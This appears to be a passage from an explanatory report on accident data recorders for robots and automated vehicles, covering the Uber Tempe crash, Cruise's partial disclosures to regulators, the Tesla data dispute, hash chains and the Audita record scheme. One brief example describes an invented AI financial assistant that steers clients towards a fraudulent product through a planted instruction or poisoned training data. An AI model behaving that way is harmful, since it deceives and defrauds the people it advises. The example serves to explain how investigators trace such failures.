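The witnesses disagreed about why the box fell. Paul said the exoskeleton had suddenly stopped responding, while the manager thought Paul was still upset and had made a wrong movement. The log supported Paul's account, because every recorded value dropped to zero when he fell. Winfield and colleagues call this unambiguous evidence of a power failure. Later in the paper, however, they recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is on and working, because a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed. In the story, the paramedic found Paul's arm too stiff to move, which a broken recorder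 would not explain. But the zeros could not show why the power had failed.

The log was less useful for the scuffle. Mike accused Paul of pushing him on purpose, and Paul denied it. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul might be telling the truth, but a fault that day had prevented the recorder from capturing the muscle signals. The investigators reported low confidence in their findings about this accident. Complete data might not have settled the dispute either, because a quick shove could fall between readings taken a second apart. None of the 12 recorded values directly measured contact with another person.

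Macrae and Hughes found the log hard to interpret without an exoskeleton specialist, and wanted a tool to plot or animate the data, much as level 5 of the IEEE scale requires. In hindsight, they would have read the log before the interviews to ask more pointed questions. They also saw a danger in reading it first, because a log can be persuasive even when it is incomplete.

The trials show that outside investigators can use such a recorder, and that it can settle a dispute between witnesses. They don't show how often the log changes investigators' conclusions, because the project did not give the same accidents to other investigators without the log and compare their findings.

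### Readable controllers and learned ones

These records worked for machines whose behaviour engineers could describe in advance. When a programmer writes a rule telling a robot to turn if an infrared reading passes a limit, the same rule can write "obstacle detected" to the log. Unless the programmer has made a mistake, the log then gives the actual reason the robot turned. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems (2017)* relies on this kind of design when it suggests that an ethical black box would let investigators discover "exactly why" a robot made a wrong decision. The box would record each step in the reasoning of the robot's ethical governor, a component that checks possible actions against moral rules.

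The recorder could still show what happened on a robot controlled by a learned system, but the decision field would be hard to fill. A neural network that steers a robot has no line of code for "obstacle detected", so another process would have to supply the text. The draft standard does not have separate fields for a rule that fired, a post-hoc explanation and a stated reason, so investigators could not tell from the entry which they were reading.

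Replay could help check such an entry, but the draft is poorly suited to it. One image every ten seconds is not enough to rerun a network that steers by a continuous camera feed. The draft also requires the recorder's version number but makes the robot's optional, although investigators would need to know exactly which software the robot was running.

In 2018 Winfield and Jirotka described working out why a neural network made a decision as "more or less impossible", and suggested using other kinds of AI instead. Makers of driverless cars have since adopted neural networks, and researchers have tried to make learned driving models produce explanations for their decisions.

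### The evidence for the trust claim

Winfield and Jirotka's second claim was that robots without a recorder are unlikely to win public trust. They supported it mainly by comparison with aviation, arguing in 2018 that people trust airliners partly because investigators examine crashes thoroughly and in public. This is plausible, but airlines also have strict safety certification and an outstanding safety record, so the comparison cannot show how much of the trust comes from the recorder. *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, by Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, makes the same comparison and adds that the box improves safety only as part of a wider investigation by people.

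The 2018 paper also cites European surveys in which the share of people with a positive view of robots fell from 70 percent in 2012 to 64 percent in 2014. In the later survey, 89 percent thought the technology needed careful management. These figures suggest that the public wants oversight, but they do not show whether a recorder would change anyone's view of robots. The published accounts of the mock accidents report no measurements of trust. The Oxford Robotics Institute describes a driverless car project intended to evaluate public acceptance of data recorders, and other researchers have since tested related claims in experiments and surveys.

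An ethical black box could also win trust that a robot does not deserve. If every robot carried one, having it would not help anyone tell a reliable robot from an unreliable one. People could learn the difference from the logs only if investigators obtained them and published their findings.

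## The Uber test-car death in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing an automated driving system in the car, a modified Volvo XC90, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise. The car logged its decisions as it drove. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses that log to explain much of what the software did in the last six seconds before impact.

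In Uber's modular system, a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras fed a perception stage that labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". Uber gave investigators data covering the car's whole 39 minutes on public roads, along with a playback of the sensor readings.

### The last ten seconds

The car was heading north in the right-hand lane at about 45 miles per hour (mph), the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, at a point with no crosswalk. The table follows the NTSB's timeline, which lists only changes, so each label and predicted path lasted until the next one.

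| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Planner and vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 35.1 | Not yet detected | None | Speeds up for a higher limit |
| 5.8 | 44.1 | Not yet detected | None | Reaches 44 mph |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in car's path | No response to her |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary; not in car's path | No response to her |
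| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in car's path | No response to her |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No response to her |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | At 3.6 seconds, plans to slow for a right turn |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in car's path | No response to her |
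| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | No response to her |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary; partly in car's path | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In car's lane; fully in its path | Can no longer steer around her; suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In car's lane; fully in its path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
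| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel, disengaging the system |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | – | Operator brakes |

The car lost several miles per hour before the impact. The planner's data show that it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction. In a record of speed alone, this would look like a late attempt to avoid Herzberg.

Volvo's control modules had separately recorded between 8 and 15 seconds of data, and investigators found that this data matched Uber's log of the car's movements. Because of a communication delay, however, Uber's log does not show whether the final slowdown began before the operator took the wheel.

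The video was more misleading, because the NTSB concluded that the street was considerably brighter than it looked on the recording. Herzberg becomes visible to the forward-facing cameras only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that nobody could have seen her much earlier. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car towards the site under the same lighting, and the officer at the wheel could see a colleague in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet away.

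### How the software discarded her history

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its likely goal and its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The goal depended on the object's classification. The software generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

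Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's tracking history. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the sensors had been detecting Herzberg for 1.4 seconds. But the label had just changed from "other" to "vehicle", so the software treated her as a new object and predicted that she would stay still. At 3.9 seconds the label was still "vehicle" and she had a short history again, so the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car would. Then the label changed again, and the software stopped using that history too.

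The same thing happened when the label became "bicycle". At 2.6 seconds the software predicted that she would stay still, and at 2.5 seconds that she would ride along the left lane. These new histories were probably too short to help much. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second moves only about 40 centimetres in 0.3 seconds, which is little evidence of a crossing when the software assumes that vehicles follow lanes.

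The error affected the planner too. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned a path to the right of Herzberg because the software had classified her as a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. When the label switched back to "bicycle" 0.3 seconds later, the software predicted that she would be fully in the car's path, and the car could no longer steer around her.

Uber's software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but even a correct label might not have been enough to save her. The software assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. It could still use a person's measured movement to predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only if it kept identifying them as a pedestrian. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk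 as a possible goal.

### The one-second delay

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g) or changing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator when this delay began.

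Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms might cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. A car that brakes hard for nothing, as in the earlier example of the tree's shadow, may be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of those 25 followed sudden braking.

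After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe. The software calculated that it could not avoid Herzberg within its limits, so it alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before impact and did not apply emergency braking.

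The delay was probably not the main reason the car failed to stop. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted force, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact when the software recognized the emergency. Immediate braking could have reduced the speed of the impact, but the car would still have been moving when it reached Herzberg. The software had taken far longer, 4.4 seconds, to recognize the danger after first detecting her. Uber later removed the delay, allowed the braking force to build up four times as fast and let the car brake to soften a crash it could not prevent.

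### Why the label kept changing

Uber's engineers had written the rules for discarding history and suppressing braking, so investigators could explain both, much as the British Board had explained Patriot's classification of the Tornado. They could not explain the perception stage in the same way, because its classifier was learned. The log shows when each label changed but not what in the sensor data caused the change.

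The NTSB comes closest to an explanation in two passages, which do not quite agree. In its account of the data, it attributes the failure to label Herzberg a pedestrian to her crossing away from a crosswalk. But by its own description of the software, the crosswalk affected a pedestrian's goal, not the label. In its later analysis, it says only that identifying objects is "a challenging task for any ADS". Neither passage explains why the classifier labeled her a vehicle at one moment and an unknown object at the next. The bicycle at her side may have affected the classification, or the training data may have included too few people walking bicycles at night.

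Investigators could have tested such ideas by replaying the recording through the original software with the bicycle edited out. The NTSB describes no such test. At the investigators' request, Uber ran the crash data through a September 2018 version of its software. That version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and began braking in time to prevent the crash.

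This test is useful evidence about the new software, but it does not show what went wrong in the old version. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the September version included changes besides those to prediction and braking, so the test cannot show which change mattered. Uber also ran the test itself, on its own software. There was no standard perception test to use instead. In *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019), NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt acknowledged to the US Senate that devising a "vision test" for an automated driving system was difficult.

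### Decisions the driving log did not contain

Investigators reviewed company documents, interviews and video of the operator to learn why Uber had built and used the car this way. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* shows that Uber trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers. The company therefore expected people to cross outside crosswalks, even though its software did not assign the goal of crossing to people there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber's self-driving unit had a technical team for system safety, but no separate division for operational safety and no formal safety plan.

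The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that their radars used the same frequencies and might interfere, and that the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities for the brakes so both systems could run together.

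Uber had also reduced the crew of its test cars. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road and another noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) notes that other developers, such as Cruise, used two people per car.

An inward-facing camera recorded the operator. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator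 would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

Uber's cameras could have revealed this habit earlier, but its managers seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

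The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed these contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency; Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The NTSB cited research showing that people monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times.

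Marc Green objects to this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*. He agrees that so many routine trips would inevitably make a person less vigilant, but finds it inexplicable that the NTSB then named that person as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. Green has a point, since Uber chose to rely on one person's attention and rarely checked it. But the operator was breaking a rule she had been taught, and her distraction was much more than a brief lapse. A more detailed log would not settle this dispute, because it is about responsibility.

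### Why this log could explain so much

If Uber's system had recorded only sensor data and driving commands, investigators would have known that the radar and lidar had detected Herzberg and that the car had not braked. They could not easily have told whether the software had failed to separate her from the background, had predicted the wrong path for her, or had recognized the danger but withheld braking. The recorded labels and predicted paths ruled out the first explanation and showed that the other two were both true at different moments.

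The labels could do this because the software used them to make decisions. When the label changed from "vehicle" to "other", the software dropped Herzberg's tracking history and changed her predicted path. Investigators also knew the rules that connected labels to predictions, and without those rules a list of changing labels would have explained little. An end-to-end model may not provide either the labels or the rules.

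Even so, investigators had to interpret the log, and their account changed. The NTSB's preliminary report, quoted by Just Auto, said that the software first classified Herzberg as an unknown object and recognized the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact, but that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving. The final report said that radar had first classified her as a vehicle, changed the time to 1.2 seconds and explained that the software could brake hard in some emergencies, after a delay. The last correction matters most, because "not enabled" suggests that someone had turned off a switch, whereas the software was following a rule about which impending crashes called for hard braking.

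Investigators relied on Uber for much of their evidence. According to the NTSB, its vehicle automation group included one representative each from Uber and Volvo, and Uber supplied both a summary of the data and the playback. Volvo's modules could confirm the car's speed, but only Uber's data contained the labels and predicted paths, so investigators had to trust the company for the evidence that explained the most. That evidence reflected badly on Uber's design, which is some reason to trust it. Investigators of later crashes involving Cruise and Tesla had more trouble obtaining complete records.

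Finding out now why the classifier's output kept changing would require the old software and its learned weights. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. For comparison, the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, updated in April 2026, lists only one other completed investigation of a crash involving a developmental ADS, a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas.

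## Cruise and Tesla: who holds the record and who may see it

Uber gave investigators the log that revealed its own design. Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), also had a detailed log when one of its driverless cars hit a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. But when Cruise briefed government agencies the next day, it did not volunteer that the car had dragged her, and three weeks later California suspended its driverless permits. In a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but a researcher later recovered them.

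Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned on the San Francisco crash. Exponent, an engineering firm, analysed the car's behaviour, and Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, examined what Cruise had told officials.

### How the car misjudged the impact

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan had waited side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car on the right. When the light turned green, both drove across the junction. A woman crossing against the pedestrian signal had already walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, which threw her into the Cruise car's path, and then fled. The table gives Exponent's timings, measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

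| Seconds | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| -2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits the woman at about 21.7 mph |
| -1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
| -0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| -0.3 | – | Software correctly classifies her for the last time |
| -0.25 | 19.1 | Software detects something ahead, begins braking and steers right |
| 0 | 18.6 | Front bumper hits her; software registers a side collision |
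| 0.23 | – | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | Car stops |
| 1.83 | – | Car moves off again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | – | Traction control activates as her body resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 | – | Mismatch in wheel rotation triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | Car stops for good |

Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software had tracked both accurately, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But it did not account for a possible collision when it planned the car's own path. Exponent says the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that the car could have avoided her by braking 0.78 seconds before impact. A car that began braking when the Nissan hit her would have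 started about two seconds earlier than necessary. Cruise redacted much of this part of the public report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the redacted text explains the discrepancy.

The more serious error came after the impact. The software used the object's tracked position just before contact to determine which side of the car it had hit. By then the woman was lying face down, and the lidar sensors used for this purpose detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered only a pull-over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the car's position as a place to stop.

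As in Tempe, the software's label for the pedestrian kept changing, but this time Exponent ruled out the changes as a cause of what the car did next. Cruise's collision software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible person, so its response depended on the woman's position rather than her label.

A camera on the left side of the car showed her feet and lower legs until the car stopped. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped because its left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues it was good that this had happened, since the car's programming would otherwise have let it travel up to 100 feet, or a whole block, looking for a safe place to stop.

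The log therefore shows what happened and which internal state caused the car to pull over. It also partly explains why the software reached that state, because it shows how little of the woman the lidar could see. Exponent read Cruise's reasons for its pullover rules, but Cruise redacted them, so the public cannot judge why its engineers let a car move off after hitting what might be a person. Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise and says it cannot guarantee that they were complete.

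### What Cruise showed its regulators

Police could have impounded the car that night, but they let Cruise take it back to its premises in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video, which ended before the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew about the dragging at that point. But a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood and had some understanding of what it meant.

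The car also held a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the whole incident. The video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until the rest of the car's data had uploaded, at 6:28. By then a senior engineer had worked out from other data that the car had probably moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath, and had told colleagues at 3:45. Staff discussed this finding at a 6 a.m. crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people.

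Cruise planned to play the full video to officials and answer any questions. Its staff called this letting the video "speak for itself". The results varied:

| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them on 3 October | When they received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator | Video kept cutting out; presenter paused it after the impact and did not resume | 3 October, about three hours later |
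| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed; nobody explained the dragging | Uploaded 13 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, several times; staff confirmed that the car had moved with the woman underneath | 3 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services | Phone call that did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
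| Journalists | Clip without the dragging; statement that the car had stopped immediately | Cruise did not show it to them |

The meeting with city officials suggests that viewers could understand the crash from the video when it played properly. Officials noticed the second movement and asked about it, and a Cruise employee seeing the video for the first time found it "very obvious". At the NHTSA meeting, officials thanked Cruise and said the video was worth a thousand words, although they had not seen the dragging.

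The DMV maintains that the footage it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who attended said Cruise had played the full video, though with connection problems, and one agreed with the DMV. When Cruise showed the department a six-camera video ten days later, a DMV official reportedly objected that it was not the one they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. The objection supports Cruise's claim about which file it played, but does not show that the file played to the end. Cruise's security analysts found the full video on the presenter's computer but could not tell which version the presenter had played. Cruise had no reliable record of what it had shown the regulator, although it could time the car's movements to a hundredth of a second.

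Bad internet connections cannot explain the omissions in Cruise's written reports to NHTSA, which must describe events before, during and after a crash. Cruise left a paralegal to draft the first report, which omitted the dragging. In its second report, a week later, Cruise said it had nothing to add. It disclosed the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide the dragging from that agency. But one interviewee had heard that, after the DMV meeting, a colleague said they had "dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors,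 but no regulators. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

The evidence is also incomplete on remote assistance, the advice that distant staff give to a driverless car. Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote team saw that evening. Notes from an earlier company interview record one operator saying "you could see and hear the bumps", and another saying that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these operators only after Cruise had laid off much of its staff. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. A recording of their screens would have been better evidence than their memories.

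The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover and that its cars might not respond safely when an incident involved a pedestrian. Given the safety concern, the DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had disclosed everything. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles for a software update, which it said would have kept the car still after the crash. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 percent of its employees.

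Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle its case and eventually paid $112,500. In 2024 it also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal case. In the criminal settlement, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, which went further than Quinn Emanuel's findings. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. The crash had badly damaged the business by then, but GM cited growing competition and the time and money the service would need.

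### The data Tesla said did not exist

The Tesla lawsuit, *Benavides v. Tesla*, arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. The driver of a Model S was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

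Evidence at the trial showed that the car had sent a file of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the data. A researcher working with the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla then found its copy. Tesla's lawyers said the company had handled the matter clumsily but had not tried to hide anything. In October 2025 the judge, Beth Bloom, sanctioned Tesla for what Electrek quotes as "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

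Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians, according to the case summary in Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. This made it much harder to argue that the sensors had missed them, so the question became why the car had not braked. Tesla answered that the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The plaintiffs also blamed Tesla's design and its marketing of Autopilot, and a log of the car's last few seconds could not settle those claims.

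In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent liable and ordered it to pay about $43 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the judgment in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which joined other business groups in July in asking the court to vacate the verdict. They object to what they call a new duty for carmakers to adopt non-standard features. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages.

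### A record that cleared the software

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a woman inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, and told police he had been using it. But the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) says data recovered from the car indicate that he overrode the system by fully pressing the accelerator. Without the pedal data, investigators would have had little evidence with which to check the driver's account.

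The reading does not explain why he pressed the pedal. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches suggest impatience with the software, but they do not show whether he was conscious at the time. The NTSB has published only preliminary information, which it says may change, so the article goes too far in saying the agency found that the driver caused the crash. The data still make it unlikely that the software accelerated the car.

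Tesla had announced the same finding three weeks earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a post in which Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said the driver had pressed the pedal "all the way to 100%". The NTSB's data later confirmed this. Until then, the public had only Tesla's account, and the company could choose which readings to publish and when. In the Key Largo case, the plaintiffs could not get the crash data from Tesla for years.

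In both crashes the accelerator overrode the software, but a jury found Tesla partly liable for the one in Key Largo. A pedal reading can show who controlled the car's speed, but not whether the company should have designed the system differently or been clearer about its limits.

### What a hash chain proves

When one party to a dispute holds the log, the others may suspect that party of changing entries. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short number calculated from data, and in a chain each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash.

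Suppose a car records its accelerator position three times. Its recorder calculates each hash by multiplying the previous hash by 17, adding the new reading and keeping the last three digits. For the first hash, it uses 5 as the previous hash. The final column shows what happens if someone later changes the second reading from 60 percent to 10 percent.

| Entry | Accelerator | Calculation | Original hash | Hash after the change |
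|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 percent | 17 × 5 + 20 = 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | 60 percent | 17 × 105 + 60 = 1,845 | 845 | 795 |
| 3 | 100 percent | 17 × 845 + 100 = 14,465 | 465 | 615 |

The third reading is the same, but its hash has changed from 465 to 615. A regulator that received the number 465 at the time of the crash can now tell that someone has altered the log. But if the company holds the only copy of every hash, it can recalculate them all and leave no trace. A forger could also easily cheat the toy formula by changing the second reading to 7 percent and the third to 1 percent, which gives a final hash of 465 again. Real systems use cryptographic hash functions, for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a match. The ethical black box draft of 2022 specifies a non-cryptographic checksum and does not chain its records.

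A matching hash proves that the log entries have not changed since the recorder calculated it, but not that they are true or complete. Cruise's software registered a side collision when the car had hit the woman with its front bumper, and a hash chain would have preserved that mistake. A recorder that never stores what a remote operator saw can still produce a valid chain.

Investigators also need a chain of custody, which documents who has held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. In San Francisco, Cruise took custody of the car from the police within hours. The Cruise and Tesla disputes were about records that other people did not receive or did not know existed, not about altered entries.

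### Certified records and grades of access

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a stronger kind of record for groups of machines that give one another orders, such as warehouse robots commanded by language models. Each machine signs its messages with a cryptographic key, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the intended effect. At regular intervals, a recorder condenses a batch of messages into one hash and chains it to the previous batch. The manufacturer, software provider, operator, insurer and regulator all hold the same hash, so none of them can rewrite the record unnoticed.

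The lists of earlier messages help reveal gaps. If a robot's message cites an order that is not in the record, the auditor knows something is missing. Audita then reports a wider range of possible responsibility, so no one can fully clear themselves by destroying evidence.

To assign responsibility, Audita discards any order whose effect never reached the accident, then runs counterfactual tests on the rest. Suppose two robots each order a conveyor belt to start, and either order alone would have injured a worker. The injury is prevented only if both orders are removed. Audita's grade is 1 divided by the total number of messages that the auditor must change or hold fixed for the test to work. Here it changes two and holds none fixed, so each robot gets a grade of 1/2. A single order that was both necessary and sufficient would get 1. The grades measure involvement and need not add up to 1.

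Audita treats blame separately. It finds a machine or person culpable only if they broke a duty registered in advance and the breach made a difference. It can also count an omission as a cause, such as a supervisor's failure to send a required stop order.

These guarantees assume that investigators can rerun the system exactly, that all influence passes through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. The second assumption would often fail in a workplace, where a person can shout an instruction across the room. If reruns do not give identical results, replay provides only statistical evidence. Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, where it cut the error in assigning responsibility about threefold. They also built test cases modelled on public records of robot accidents, and Audita correctly recovered the responsibility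 they had assigned in advance. These tests check the calculations well, but a real accident has no known right answer to compare against, and the parties may dispute which duties applied.

Audita would do little to explain the Cruise crash, because the crucial mistake happened inside one car's software. Du and Chen say Audita audits the event, not the model. It could certify that a component had reported a side collision, but investigators would still have to work out why the component did so.

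A sealed record is also of little use to an investigator who cannot obtain it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations into three grades according to what the investigator can reach:

| Access | What the investigator has | What the findings can support |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Model weights, training data and development records, as well as logs | Detailed causal account that others can reproduce |
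| Grey-box | Logs, settings and records of the system in use, but not the model's weights or training data | Partial reconstruction and probable causes |
| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and visible behaviour | Low-confidence findings about behaviour |

They illustrate the grades with an invented financial assistant that begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm using it can check its logs for a malicious instruction, and the model's developer can look for poisoned training data. An outside regulator sees only the harmful advice and may have to build a substitute model to study. Because their access differs, the three can support different conclusions about the same failure.

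Real investigations fit the grades less neatly, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge. Exponent read Cruise's design documents, inspected the car and questioned the company's engineers, but its list of evidence does not include the weights or training data of Cruise's learned components. Exponent's access was therefore somewhere between grey-box and white-box. On 3 October the DMV saw only what Cruise chose to play on a screen. The plaintiffs in Florida gained better access when their researcher recovered the data from the car.

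An investigator's grade of access depends partly on the law, including the UN recording rules of 2026, and partly on whether the company cooperates. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that AI developers have no standard procedure for handing over evidence. Outsiders also have no established way to confirm which version of a model was running, so if a company updates its software after an incident, they could end up testing the wrong version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that investigators with full access hash and sign the weights and datasets as soon as they collect them.

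The grades also assume that investigators know what evidence exists, but the plaintiffs in Florida did not. If the car had automatically sent a signed hash of its crash file to an independent body, they could have proved that the file existed without waiting for anyone to recover it. The hash would not have revealed the file's contents, but Tesla would have found it much harder to say that there was nothing to produce.

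## Waymo and the school buses, 2025 to 2026

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on its side, were extended. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

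This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (March 2026). Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting.

Records of both the question and the answer survived in Austin, whereas investigators of the Cruise crash could not establish exactly what that company's remote staff had seen. Several companies told Senator Edward Markey in early 2026 that they log these exchanges. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the driverless-truck company Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the software and links each session to that person. Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote in a separate reply to Markey that Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle.

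### What the wrong answer explains

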